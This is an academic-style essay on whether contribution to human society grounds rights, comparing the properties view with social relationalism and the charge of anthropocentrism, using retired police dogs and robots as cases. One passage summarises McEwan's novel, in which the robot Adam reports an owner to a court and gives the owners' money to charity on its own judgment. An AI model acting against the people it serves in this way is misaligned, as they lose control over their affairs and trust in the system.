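# Can contribution to human society justify rights? Social relationalism and the charge of anthropocentrism

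## Rights, moral status and what can ground them

Moral philosophers disagree about what gives a being rights. Much of the literature grounds rights in a being's own capacities, such as the ability to suffer or reason. Social relationalists ground them in the being's relations with others, and one version of their view ties rights to what a being contributes to human society. Critics call this version anthropocentric because it seems to make every creature's rights depend on its usefulness to humans.

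Two dogs are the same breed and age, equally healthy and equally able to feel pain. One worked for a police force for seven years, finding explosives and missing people, while the other spent those years in a back garden. Does the first dog have rights that the second lacks?

Some governments act as though contribution to human society justifies rights, and give retired working animals benefits that pets do not receive. The Florida Senate's *Care for Retired Police Dogs Program* (2024), the text of a state statute, funds veterinary care for dogs with five years' service, or three if an injury in the line of duty ended the dog's career. The legislature lists the dogs' "significant contributions to the residents of this state" among its reasons. The 2024 text caps payments at $1,500 a year for each dog, while Saric's *'A well-earned life'*, a 2026 newspaper report, gives the cap as $5,000.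 Massachusetts set up a similar fund in 2026, according to Nygard's *Mass. law sets aside state funding to cover medical, trauma care*. Poland has secured retirement benefits for police, border guard and fire service dogs and horses, according to ABC News' *Poland thanks military dogs for their service by giving them army ranks*. Vet Times' *Charity's police dog vet bill plea to Defra* (2026) reports that the British government has "no plans" for such a scheme, although about 55,000 people signed a petition for one.

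### Claim-rights

Whether any of these payments honours a right held by the dog depends on what "right" means, and people use the word for several things. A right to pick up a shell on the beach is only the absence of a duty not to. A ship's captain's right to give orders is a power to create duties for others. The kind at issue with the two dogs is a claim-right. On the standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it.

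The words "to A" matter most. A rich person who gives nothing to charity may act wrongly without breaking a duty to any particular charity. Someone who breaks a promise, however, wrongs the promisee and owes that person an apology and perhaps compensation. Claims also vary in where they come from and whom they bind. An employee's claim to wages comes from a contract and binds one employer, while a child's claim against abuse binds everyone and needs no contract.

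Florida's scheme pays the former handler or the adopter, who must send in a paid invoice, and payments stop for the year once the appropriation runs out. If anybody has a legal claim under the statute, it is that person. The dog benefits, but one can benefit from a duty without having a right to its performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose spouse holds a winning lottery ticket. That person has a powerful interest in the payout but no right that the lottery pay the spouse. Supporters of the Massachusetts law plainly have more in mind than a benefit to the dogs. James LaMonte, the police handler who wrote the first proposal for it, described something people owe to the dogs, a responsibility to stand beside them when their service is complete.

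Immanuel Kant thought people could not have duties to a dog. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* quotes, he argues that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer serve damages his own humanity but does not fail in a duty to the dog. Kant also holds that cruelty to animals hardens people in their dealings with one another. The encyclopedia objects that someone who sets a cat on fire wrongs the cat, whatever the act does to the person's character.

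Philosophers also disagree about whether animals can hold claims. On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over another's duty, including the power to waive it. Infants, animals and comatose adults have no such control, so on this theory they have no rights. Neither of the two dogs would therefore have rights, regardless of any police work. The exclusion of infants is a serious objection to the theory. The interest theory ties rights to what is good for the holder. In the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's version, a being that can hold rights has one when some aspect of its well-being is a sufficient reason for placing others under a duty. The question about service is worth asking only if something closer to the interest theory is correct.

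### Moral status and legal status

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines moral status, also called moral standing, as mattering morally for one's own sake, at least a little. Others can wrong a being with moral status. By contrast, someone who smashes a car wrongs at most its owner. Some philosophers think that moral status comes in degrees, and call the highest degree full moral status. Full moral status brings a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer.

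A being's legal status is the position a legal system gives it, which can differ from its moral status. Courts treat all humans and some corporations as persons, and animals as property. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group, has gone to court in New York to have particular chimpanzees recognised as legal persons. Nygard reports that the Massachusetts law recognises working dogs as trained public servants and no longer as the property of their departments. Much animal law classifies animals by function in this way. Kymlicka (2022), in *Membership Rights for Animals*, writes of "human use typologies" that govern how people deal with domesticated animals.

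Legal status also varies from country to country, but moral status cannot. Florida can cover a retired police dog's vet bills, while Britain has no national scheme for a dog with the same record. If seven years of service give a dog a moral claim to care, dogs in both places have that claim, and the British government is failing to honour it. If service creates no such claim, Florida is giving its dogs more than it owes them.

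### Basic, membership and earned rights

Rights differ in what a being must be or have done to hold them. Basic rights, such as the right not to be tortured, hold against everyone and do not depend on the holder's relations. Membership rights come with belonging to a particular society. In *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, the political theorists Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) explain the difference with wolves and dogs. Dogs are domesticated wolves, so the two have the same intrinsic moral status. But humans brought dogs into their society, bred them to be dependent and drew them into shared work. Kymlicka and Donaldson argue that this creates obligations to dogs that humans do not have to wolves. The membership rights they list include residence, protection from fire and flood, health care, and disability and retirement benefits.

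In GBS Schweiz's interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, Kymlicka makes the same point about human passengers. Nobody may kill, torture or experiment on any of them, but this doesn't settle which of them may stay, work or vote. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between the two kinds of right. Alasdair Cochrane objects to treating health care as a right of citizenship for domesticated animals, and Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) reply to him.

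Earned rights come from something the holder did. They belong to a larger class that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called special rights, which arise from a transaction or a relationship. In an example from Pomona College teaching notes on Hart, A promises B a pencil, which gives B a right to it against A. B did nothing to earn this right, whereas a worker earns a right to wages through labour.

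The same benefit can be a membership right in one scheme and an earned right in another. A state may pay a pension to every elderly resident, and an employer may pay one in return for thirty years' work. The right is earned if changing the work changes the entitlement. By this test, Florida's statute treats veterinary care for retired police dogs as something the dog earns, even though the money goes to a human. Neither a police dog that retires uninjured after four years of good service nor a family pet qualifies, although the pet belongs to Florida society as much as any police dog.

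### What it means to ground a right

The ground of a right is whatever makes somebody owe the corresponding duty. An employer must pay an employee because of their contract and the work done under it, and without these the employee would have no claim to the pay.

Service to a society can lead people to recognize a right, or be evidence for it, without grounding it. Suppose a legislature denies a minority the vote, then grants it after members of the minority serve with distinction in a war. Their service caused the change, but it need not have grounded the right. If they were entitled to the vote all along, their service only led others to admit it. Service can also be evidence. A dog that learns to search a collapsed building shows memory, attention and trust, which are reasons to think it has a mind. If its mind grounds its rights, then an untrained dog with a similar mind has the same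 rights, and the training only made them easier to notice.

Sven Nyholm presses a distinction of this sort against two philosophers of technology who defend the relational approach, in a passage that *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, 2025) quotes. Nyholm grants that people seldom decide how to treat another being by first establishing what mental properties it has. But he says it does not follow that those properties play no important role in determining which treatment is appropriate. A relationalist can reply that relations both lead people to treat a being in a certain way and make that treatment appropriate. Nyholm's point still means that an account of how people come to care about working dogs cannot, by itself, show that the work gives the dogs their rights.

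A right can also be grounded in something outside its holder. Raz holds that a journalist's right to protect sources rests on the public's interest in independent media, because the journalist's own interest would be too weak. The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that this contradicts Raz's own definition of a right, which requires the holder's interest to be sufficient. Whether or not Kamm is right, the example bears on the police dog. Florida's legislature also found that police dogs are an "extremely cost-effective means of crime control". If the public's interest in cheap policing were the whole ground of a dog's claim to care, the claim would lapse once caring for old dogs stopped serving that interest. A claim based on the dog's seven years of work would survive, because later events can't change the fact that the dog did that work.

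### The properties view

The most familiar account of what grounds moral status is the properties view, on which status depends on features of the being itself. Coeckelbergh sets it out as an inference in three steps:

1. Having property P is enough to give a being moral status S.
2. A particular entity, E, has P.
3. Therefore E has S.

If P is sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain, then both dogs have the status it confers, because both are sentient. The police work plays no part in the reasoning. Other candidates for P include rationality, autonomy (Kant's choice) and being the subject of a life that can go well or badly for the one living it (the animal rights theorist Tom Regan's proposal).

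As it stands, the inference can show that a being has moral status, but not that it lacks it. A robot's lack of sentience counts against its having moral status only if we add the premise that sentience is necessary as well as sufficient. Many defenders of the view do add such a premise, and it causes much of the trouble. Kant's standard excludes infants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* identifies accounts based on individual attributes as the main source of the claim that some human beings lack full moral status. A lower standard such as sentience includes these people, but it also includes most animals on the same terms, which Regan welcomes and most people do not accept.

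Even agreement on a property may not settle who qualifies. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that most of the candidate properties come in degrees, so a theory has to justify how much is enough. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also question how anyone can establish that a given animal or machine has the property. They take such difficulties as a reason to start from relations instead.

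The properties view is a theory of moral status, and so of basic rights. Someone who holds it can agree that rights to wages depend on work and rights to residence depend on membership. Kymlicka and Donaldson accept both positions, holding that sentience is sufficient for inviolable rights to life and liberty and that shared social life adds the rights of citizens. Rejecting the properties view therefore requires a stronger claim than that relations matter.

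### Three claims about contribution

The claim that contribution grounds rights can mean at least three things: that contribution is necessary, so a being that contributes nothing has no rights; that it is sufficient, so anything that contributes has rights; or only that it adds to the rights a being already has. One can accept the third claim and reject the other two. For example, someone might believe that workers earn a right to a pension, and also that newborn babies have rights before they have contributed anything.

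Each of the three positions has defenders among philosophers who write about special relationships. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, Elizabeth Anderson considers a capacity for mutual accommodation with moral agents necessary for having rights. Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is sufficient for full moral status, while Bonnie Steinbock holds that it only enhances a status the child has on other grounds.

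Each claim also changes with the kind of right involved. It is close to a truism that work is necessary for a right to wages, but an argument for that does not support the drastic claim that work is necessary for the right not to be tortured. Five cases distinguish the claims even without settling the difficult question of what counts as contributing.

A wild wolf can suffer, but it belongs to no human society and has contributed nothing to one. If it has a right not to be tortured, contribution is not necessary for basic rights. A retired working dog has the same kind of mind as the wolf, but it lives in a human household and served people until it was no longer useful. Kant discusses such a dog, and the example raises the question of whether a contribution still counts after it has ended.

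A child with a profound cognitive disability can feel, has a family and belongs to a society, but may never make a measurable economic contribution. Most people are certain that this child has full moral status, and more certain of it than of any theory that explains why.

The fourth case is a stranger, an ordinary adult in a place whose people we have never traded with, spoken to or fought. The stranger has every property that philosophers might require for moral status, but no relation to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar case against relational accounts. If a human infant's protection came only from its ties to other humans, a visiting Martian would have no reason not to kill it. But moral status is supposed to give every moral agent, including the Martian, such a reason.

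The last case is a useful robot that works all day and that people would miss. By stipulation it has no experiences, so nothing can go well or badly for it. Whether any actual machine is like this is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists cars and hammers among the things that nobody seems to regard as right-holders, and AI networks among those that theorists disagree about. If contribution is sufficient for rights, the robot has them, and it is hard to explain why a very useful hammer does not.

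## What social relationalism claims

Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a philosophy blog, sums up the social relationalists' "relational turn" as the proposal that we should focus less on what nonhuman beings are in themselves and more on how we relate to them. Coeckelbergh (2014) acknowledges, in a paper on the moral standing of machines, that common sense tends to put a robot in the same class as a hammer. The properties view explains this by the fact that neither has an inner life, but social relationalists think that is the wrong place to look for an explanation.

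This is compatible with the properties view if it is only advice about where to direct attention. Relationalists usually make the stronger claim that a being's relations give it its moral status.

### From doubt to reversal

The case for social relationalism starts with doubts about basing moral standing on properties. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh point out that a property such as sentience is hard to detect, and ask how anyone could know which property is the right one. Jecker and Atuire (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, add that people once defined personhood by high intellect and autonomy, and used that test to exclude women, non-white people and people with cognitive impairments.

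None of this shows that properties don't matter. A doctor who can't tell whether an unconscious patient is in pain has reason to give pain relief precisely because pain matters. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh mention a rival, Jeff Sebo, who reasons in this way about AI and thinks that a high probability of sentience may be enough for moral status. Relationalists therefore need an argument of their own, and they find it in the order in which people do things. On the properties view, we first find out what a being is and then work out how to treat it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think the real order is the reverse:

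1. We meet another being within some social relation, and respond to it as someone who matters or as a mere thing.
2. That response settles its moral status.
3. Afterwards we attribute to it the properties that seem to justify our response.

Few families ask whether a puppy is sentient before they name it and treat it as one of the household. They mention its feelings only if somebody asks why they treat it that way. Industrial farming, by contrast, treats pigs as raw material, and people who know pigs only as meat seldom wonder what a pig's life is like. The first and third steps describe human behaviour, so psychologists could test them. Most of the controversy is about the second, which is a moral claim.

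### Coeckelbergh on appearance and language

Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, quotes an early statement of Coeckelbergh's version, from 2010. In it, Coeckelbergh gives up the demand for certain knowledge of a being's real features and bases moral status on how those features appear to us within a particular relation and the social structures around it. A companion robot and a welding robot could then differ in moral status even if the same kind of computer controls both.

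Coeckelbergh's 2012 book, *Growing Moral Relations*, asks what must be in place before anyone can ascribe moral status. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's answer is social relations, language and technology. When a farmer looks at a pig, for example, the word "livestock" and the machinery of the slaughterhouse have already shaped what the farmer sees.

In 2023 Coeckelbergh went further and argued that language helps to create moral status. A registrar who pronounces two people married creates the marriage rather than reporting it. Similarly, someone who says that refugees have human rights may be helping to give them those rights as well as describing their status.

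The comparison with marriage has an obvious weakness. A registrar's words work because a legal system has given registrars the authority to marry people, but nobody has been given such authority over moral status. If everybody had it, two people who disagreed about whether fish have moral status would just be issuing opposite decrees, whereas in fact they give each other reasons. Coeckelbergh allows for a weaker reading, on which declarations explain how a society comes to recognise moral status and leave open whether the society is right. A defender of the properties view could accept this reading.

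### Gunkel on faces and roles

Gunkel starts from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins in the encounter with another's "face". The word stands for the appeal that another makes to me, which I have to answer before I know what sort of being is making it. Levinas had human beings in mind, but Gunkel extends the idea to animals and thinks we should at least be open to extending it to robots.

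Gunkel also makes a more sociological argument in his 2023 book *Person, Thing, Robot*. According to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, the argument is that the roles robots and AI systems play in human society can and should determine their moral and legal standing.

These two ideas fit together poorly. A refugee at the door has a face in Levinas's sense without having done anything for the people inside. A warehouse robot has a role even if nobody has ever felt that it was appealing to them. A theory about roles could lead to the contribution view, but a theory about faces leads away from it, because the other has a claim on us before doing anything for us.

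### An African relational account

Philosophers in sub-Saharan Africa worked with relational ideas long before the debate about robots. Many of them use the word *ubuntu*, roughly "humanness", and the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Personhood in this sense is a high standing, more than moral status alone, that people reach by degrees as they take their place in a community. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that one generally becomes more of a person with age.

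Jecker and Atuire apply this to two robots from novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is the companion of a sick girl. She is loyal and kind, and the girl loves her. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is sentient and reasons about morality better than his owners do. But he reports one of them for lying in court and gives their money to charity, and the other owner smashes his head with a hammer. Jecker and Atuire conclude that Klara is a person and Adam is not. They write that to be a person, it is sufficient to perform honourably in one's social roles, give to one's community and have others' love.

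Adam's case should worry a relationalist. He can suffer, and he falls short largely because he told an awkward truth and the household came to hate him. Jecker and Atuire soften the result by saying he is not a mere object either, since any being that has a relation to humans deserves some respect. They also cite the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, who holds that people still owe decent conduct to a human being who has failed to become a person. This minimum can't depend on social success, because it is owed to humans who have failed socially.

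Thaddeus Metz, whose view Jecker and Atuire discuss, holds that a being's moral status depends on its capacity to take part in communal relationships with humans. It can take part as a subject, by thinking of itself as part of a "we" and acting for others' sake. It can also take part as an object, when others are able to identify with it and care for it, even if it could never respond. Metz refers to "normal" human relating, and Jecker and Atuire reject the word "normal" as biased against disabled people.

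### Actual relations and the capacity to relate

Which entities have moral status depends on whether a relation must exist or only be possible. Sætra illustrates the choice with Paro, a robotic seal. If actual relations confer status, someone who grows fond of one Paro has responsibilities to that seal but none to the identical seals still in the warehouse. The environmental philosopher Clare Palmer takes a position of this kind, in which actual interactions create responsibilities. If the capacity to relate is enough, every Paro has moral status.

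If status depends on actual relations, a being can lose it when its last friend dies. The capacity for relations is a more stable basis, but it is a property of the being itself, so Sætra concludes that relying on it leads straight back to the properties view.

Whether people can care for a creature depends on people as well as on the creature. If human psychology changed so that nobody could warm to reptiles, a tortoise would lose the capacity to be an object of human care, even if the tortoise itself stayed the same. It would still be sentient, so Metz's capacity to be an object is unlike sentience in this respect. The capacity to be a subject looks much more like an ordinary mental property, because a being needs a certain kind of mind to think of itself as part of a "we".

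### Which relations?

Relationalists seldom say which of the many kinds of relation justify rights. The relation could be affection, which an owner may have felt even for a dog that spent seven years in a back garden. It could be dependence, such as a newborn's on whoever feeds it. It could be shared membership, which connects people who live under the same laws, including those who have never had a job. It could also be a role, which is a position with expectations attached. The holder of a role need not produce any benefit, so a lighthouse keeper still has one in a year when no ship passes.

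Contribution differs from all of these because it concerns what others have gained. An anonymous bone marrow donor may save the life of someone abroad they will never meet, and so contribute a great deal without affection, dependence or shared membership. A police dog probably stands in all five relations at once, which is one reason it is hard to tell what the dog's service itself adds.

Social relationalism therefore does not entail the contribution view. A relationalist can say that love or dependence confers moral status and that usefulness is irrelevant to it. The contribution view does not entail relationalism either, since a defender of the properties view can accept earned rights.

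Relationalism leaves room for contribution, though, and several of its defenders have moved some way in that direction. Gunkel's appeal to social roles is one example. Coeckelbergh suggested in 2010 that some robots might receive "soft rights", weaker than human rights, because they take part in social life. Jecker and Atuire come closest, since giving to the community is part of their sufficient condition for being a person. Even they mean more than usefulness. Adam earned large sums for his owners by trading on a home computer, but in Jecker and Atuire's view this did not help make him a person.

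### The dispute over hidden properties

Several critics suspect that relationalists rely on properties after all. Sætra calls relationalism a camouflaged version of the properties view, because how we relate to others depends on what they are like. Someone who sincerely ignores species and judges others only by how well they get on together will probably still favour the same beings, since those with humanlike properties are the easiest to get on with. Designers now build such properties into social robots.

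Abootaleb Safdari made a similar complaint in 2025, calling Coeckelbergh's relationalism "superficial" because it risks returning to the approach it was meant to replace. Sven Nyholm similarly argues that even if people respond before they reason, properties may still determine which response is appropriate. Joshua Gellers, who defends a relational approach to the rights of robots, looks for a compromise. He observes that Coeckelbergh leaves room for properties as they appear to us within a social setting, and according to Sætra, Gellers accepts that his own approach must draw on the properties view to some extent.

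Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to do without properties, only to change their function. They then turn Sætra's charge around, arguing that the properties view is itself relationalism in disguise because people decide who matters and afterwards find the properties that seem to explain the decision. They support this with Kant's idea that we never have access to what something is in itself, only to how it appears to us.

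Sætra's objection does not establish that relationalism is a form of the properties view. For that, Sætra would have to show that properties justify the treatment, and not only that they bring the relation about. A firm hires an engineer because of her skill, so their relation depends on one of her properties. But her skill is not what entitles her to wages, since the firm owes nothing to an equally skilled engineer it turned away. Similarly, a dog's warmth and expressive eyes might lead people to take it in without being the basis of what they then owe it.

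Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's reply has the same gap, as Nyholm's point shows. A judge may have a hunch about a case before reading the file, but the evidence still determines whether the verdict is correct.

The problem would be clear if a society that treated fish as things learned that fish suffer on the hook. Most people would say that its anglers had been hurting fish all along without knowing it, and that this was bad for the fish even when nobody cared. But if the human response confers moral status, no fish was wronged until that response changed. A relationalist can reply that the society now sees its past differently, but the anglers have surely learned something about fish, not just about themselves.

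Kant's idea that we can't know anything as it is in itself does not support the reply, because it applies as much to social relations, which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe as "objectively observable", as to minds. And people can still investigate the difference, within the world as it appears to us, between a dog yelping in pain and a recording of a yelp. So the reply is a fair warning about how people come to ascribe moral status, but it fails to explain what gives a being that status.

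### Relativism

If our response to a being settles its status, that response seemingly cannot be wrong. Vincent Müller and Kęstutis Mosakas both charge relationalists with relativism on similar grounds. *Thinking unwise* makes the same charge and also concludes that relationalists cannot give people enough guidance about what to do.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that relativism need not mean that anything goes. They quote the rhetorician Robert Scott, who takes it to mean that people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them. They also prefer the term "ethical pluralism", which Charles Ess uses for shared norms that cultures interpret differently. Coeckelbergh adds that once a community has established a being's moral status, that status is a social fact, like the value of a banknote, and no individual can abolish it by disagreeing.

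This answers the worry about individual whim, but it does not help a group that a whole society excludes. Where everyone with a voice agrees that slaves are property, their status as property is also a stable social fact. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would condemn such a society. They present their approach as a way to challenge the power of some groups to dictate the standing of others, and they want "mutual recognition" instead. If this demand holds even in societies that reject it, relationalists have a fixed moral principle and need to defend it. Otherwise, the slaveholders have made no mistake by the standards of their own society.

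Social AI makes the need for a standard more pressing. Companies design chatbots and companion robots to evoke the responses that people have to one another, and *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) concludes that we can't take the moral appearance of such interactions at face value. We need some further ground for distinguishing relations that confer moral status from those that only seem to. Sætra makes a related point with the volleyball that the castaway in the film *Cast Away* treats as a friend. A relationalist who wants to exclude the volleyball has to explain why that relation doesn't count. The obvious explanation is that there is nobody in the volleyball to relate to, but that appeals to a fact about the volleyball rather than about the relation.

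### The problem of strangers

Relations also seem to bind only the people who stand in them. A father owes his daughter a bedtime story and his neighbours do not, but her moral status gives everyone a reason not to kill her. Sætra notes that critics regularly raise this problem against the ethics of care, an older tradition that also starts from relationships, because it offers too little to strangers with whom we have no ties. Jecker and Atuire cite Jeff McMahan, who accepts a limit of this kind. On his view, a tie of birth gives humans, but not Martians, a reason to grant equal moral status to people with severe cognitive impairments.

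One reply is that outsiders should respect other people's relationships, so her father's love gives the neighbours a reason not to hurt the girl. That is true, but it makes her safety depend on him and leaves a hermit whom nobody remembers without protection.

A follower of Levinas has a better answer. On this view, the stranger is the typical case of the other who makes a claim on me, and I stand in a relation to anyone I can harm. This covers the stranger and the hermit, and it gives the Martian a reason to spare the infant. But I can also damage a stone. If encountering the stranger creates a duty and encountering the stone does not, something about the stranger must explain the difference.

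Strangers are the easiest case for Metz's appeal to capacities. We could befriend the stranger or the hermit, even if we never will. In these cases the relational account gives the result most people want by moving much closer to the properties view.

### Combining the two approaches

Some philosophers have tried to use both views, since each has trouble with cases that the other handles well. Paul Showler treats the properties view and relationalism as compatible strategies for deliberating about moral status, each suited to different practical problems. An official who sets limits on painful experiments might ask which animals can feel pain, while a family deciding what to do about an old dog might think about the years it has spent with them.

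Showler (2024), in *Putting the Pragmatic Account of Moral Status to Work*, responds to two criticisms from John-Stewart Gordon. Gordon asked for a clearer account of when to use which strategy, and objected that Showler seems to conflate finding the grounds of moral status with making ethical decisions. Others are still looking for a single standard. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, find shortcomings in both the property-based and the relational criteria and propose the continuity of a relation instead.

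Gordon's second objection matters most for the contribution view. Suppose the official and the family both deliberate well. The official considers the dog's capacity for pain, the family considers its years of companionship, and both may conclude that nobody should hurt it. They could still disagree about whether a stray with the same capacity for pain, but no years of companionship, has the same right.

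## The objection that social relationalism is anthropocentric

If a stray dog has weaker rights than a family's companion because no human has befriended it, humans seem to control which animals matter. This is awkward for relationalists such as Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, who count freedom from anthropocentric bias, the habit of putting humans at the centre of ethics, among the strengths of their approach. They write that humans "need not be the moral reference point". Sætra had already argued in 2021 that relationalism puts humans back at the centre in a new way, and Nicholas Barrow made a similar charge in 2022 in *Thinking unwise*.

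People use "anthropocentric" both for a truism about human knowledge and for the belief that only humans matter. How serious the charge is depends on which meaning the critics intend.

### Senses of "anthropocentrism"

Perspectival anthropocentrism is the fact that humans make moral judgments from a human point of view. Zanghellini (2025), in *Affirming animal rights, anthropocentrically*, calls it "epistemic" and gives the example of caring for a dog. The owner relies on human observation and empathy and the writings of human scientists, and projects quite a few human wishes onto the dog. Zanghellini quotes the environmental philosopher Eugene Hargrove's point that a person trying to imagine life as a bat or a mountain is still a human imagining it.

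Axiological anthropocentrism is the view that other beings have value only because humans value them or because they serve human purposes. Sætra compares it to the old view of nature as a chain in which water serves plants, plants serve animals and animals serve people, except that God no longer assigns the purposes.

Ethical anthropocentrism is the view that only humans, or chiefly humans, count morally. It is easily confused with axiological anthropocentrism, but someone can hold either view without the other. If a nation gave whales the same moral standing as its citizens, purely because its people find whales sublime, its view would be anthropocentric only in the axiological sense. Someone who believes that God gave moral status to humans alone holds the ethical view without the axiological one.

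Writers also distinguish strong from weak anthropocentrism. On the strong form, everything that isn't human is an instrument for human benefit. Some university teaching notes, *The Question of Moral Standing or Intrinsic Value and the Anthropocentric Answer*, quote Baxter, who held that penguins matter "because people enjoy seeing them walk on rocks". On Hargrove's weak form, people can value penguins for the penguins' own sake, but people still do the valuing. *Weak Anthropocentrism’s Future* points out that Hargrove did not invent weak anthropocentrism. In Bryan Norton's earlier version, all value resides in humans, but only their considered preferences count, not their passing desires. The teaching notes use "weak anthropocentrism" for a mild ethical anthropocentrism, the view that nonhumans are of peripheral concern.

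Perspectival anthropocentrism cannot be a fault, because nobody can avoid it. People can only be careless about it, as when an owner assumes that a tortoise wants company. Ethical anthropocentrism is a fault if it means discounting an animal's pain for no good reason, and philosophers disagree about whether the fact that an animal isn't human is ever a good enough reason.

Axiological anthropocentrism poorly explains why cruelty to animals is wrong. Suppose a hiker finds a wild wolf in a snare and torments it for fun. The strong form gives us grounds to object only if some human loses by it. Hargrove's weak form lets us object on the wolf's behalf, but only because somebody values wolves for their own sake. If everyone stopped valuing them that way, we would lose our grounds to object, although the wolf would suffer just as much. Norton thinks the philosopher Katie McShane's criticisms of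 anthropocentrism affect only the strong form. McShane (2008) replies in *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of ʻLoveʼ* that they apply to both.

### The argument in steps

The objection to relationalism has three premises and an intermediate conclusion, and ends in an accusation:

1. A being's moral status depends on its relations.
2. The relations that count are relations with humans, as humans experience them.
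3. So a being's moral status depends on humans.
4. A theory on which every other being's moral status depends on humans is anthropocentric.
5. That is a fault in the theory.

Relationalists accept the first premise, although philosophers such as Metz, who appeal to a capacity for relations, accept it only in a diluted form.

The second has plenty of support in the relationalists' own writings. In 2010, under the heading *Towards a social-relational approach*, Coeckelbergh's test was how a being's features appear "to us". In 2025, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh wrote that moral status depends on how another being "stands in relationship to us" and on how we decide to respond. They also say that a being's interactions with "humans and other beings" could give rise to duties, but the animal relationships they go on to discuss, such as domestication and environmental stewardship, involve humans.

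Even sympathetic readers disagree about how human-centred the theory is. Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, calls Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's approach only modestly relational because it still deals with human properties. In a later reply, Puzio reports Joshua Gellers's objection that the "us" in Coeckelbergh's phrase already includes more than humans. That reading would protect the theory from the second premise, but it is hard to apply. Coeckelbergh set out to explain how moral status is ascribed, and although a wolf can respond to its pups, few would say that it ascribes moral status to them.

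### One-sided relations

The words "as humans experience them" matter as much as the word "humans". In the ethics of care and in relational writing about animals, only mutual relationships are worth considering. Sætra argues that writers on robots have dropped this requirement. For them, the relation consists of how people perceive and treat the robot, and what happens inside the robot is irrelevant.

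This extends moral status to too many things. Besides the castaway's volleyball, Sætra mentions a child's security blanket. If each person's experience decides which relations count, the blanket may have moral status because the child is devoted to it. If an objective test decides, somebody has to choose and apply it. Sætra concludes that relationalism does not give universal answers about moral status, and that the real issue becomes the political one of who decides.

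A relationalist could say that we should respect the blanket for the child's sake. That is sensible, but the duty is then owed to the child. The relationalist would also concede that a strong attachment can matter morally without giving its object any moral status.

Barrow discusses a harder case, in which American soldiers held a funeral for a military robot they called Boomer and awarded it two medals. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, who oppose robot rights, say that when people treat a machine well they are acknowledging the humans who made it, and that falling in love with an espresso machine would not give it rights. Barrow thinks the relationalist has a good answer to the first point. The soldiers honoured Boomer but not the many other robots of the same model, which had the same makers, so the soldiers' history with Boomer must explain the ceremony.

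Social relationalism explains the ceremony, but not whether anyone owed it to Boomer. If the robot had no experiences, only the soldiers felt loyalty and grief. They may have needed the funeral, and an officer who banned it might have wronged them. None of this requires Boomer to have had a claim, so the case fits Sætra's complaint better than relationalism.

### Judge and jury

In 2012 Gunkel complained that humans write the criteria for being a person and then act as "both judge and jury" on who meets them. Barrow applies the same complaint to Gunkel's own view. Relationalists set no criteria in advance, but a human still decides each case. Humans also largely control whether a relation exists, since they can invite a robot or a dog into their home or leave it outside. Coeckelbergh noticed the tension in 2012, writing that Gunkel wanted to end "anthropocentric domination" and yet thought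 that "it is up to us to decide".

Gunkel has himself made Sætra's objection, against Kate Darling. Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, has suggested protecting some of them partly because mistreating them may harm us. Gunkel replied that this was "thoroughly anthropocentric", because "what ultimately matters is how 'we' see things". Yet in 2025 he and Coeckelbergh wrote of robots and AI systems that "what ultimately matters is how we interact with these technologies and perceive them". It is difficult to see why the objection would apply to Darling's position but not to theirs. In their 2025 chapter, they reply to the charges of relativism and of hidden properties, quoting Sætra on the latter, but they do not answer the charge of anthropocentrism.

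Relationalists can reply that even if moral status depends on a relation with humans, humans may not settle it as they please. A father's duties to his daughter depend on his being her father, but he can't cancel them by losing interest in her. Likewise, a family that takes in a puppy owes it food and shelter even after the novelty wears off. Barrow acknowledges that relationalists have to go by the social relations that already exist.

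This limits human power without removing it. The family was free to leave the puppy where it was, and nobody has taken in the wolf. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also say that our response to a being helps settle its status, which gives humans more discretion than fathers have.

A jury can convict an innocent person, because its verdict doesn't make the defendant guilty. Humans have to act as judge and jury about animals on any theory, including the properties view, since no other creature on Earth could do it. This is objectionable if their verdict creates the facts, but tolerable as long as there is something for them to get right. So the third step of the argument is much more damaging if "depends on humans" means that human responses make it true that a being matters than if it means that humans have to find out whether it does.

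### Sætra's verdict

Sætra argues that relationalism is axiologically anthropocentric, because it bases a being's standing entirely on how humans perceive it and relate to it. It is not ethically anthropocentric, since relationalists don't claim that humans are superior, and their approach could grant standing to any animal or machine. Sætra calls the result "neo-anthropocentrism". It avoids human chauvinism, the prejudice that humans alone deserve consideration, but is still anthropocentric.

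The whale example fits this diagnosis. A relationalist nation could treat whales as equals, and no one could then accuse it of chauvinism. But its whaling past would raise the same problem as the anglers' treatment of fish.

Sætra does not regard anthropocentrism as bad in itself. He suggests that relationalists might call their theory weakly anthropocentric in Hargrove's sense and argue that this is better than being strongly anthropocentric. Barrow also thinks they could admit the charge. This would be more candid, but they would have to stop claiming that avoiding anthropocentrism is one of their strengths. They would also need to show that the fifth step is mistaken and that their anthropocentrism is not a fault.

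### Whether a human viewpoint is a fault

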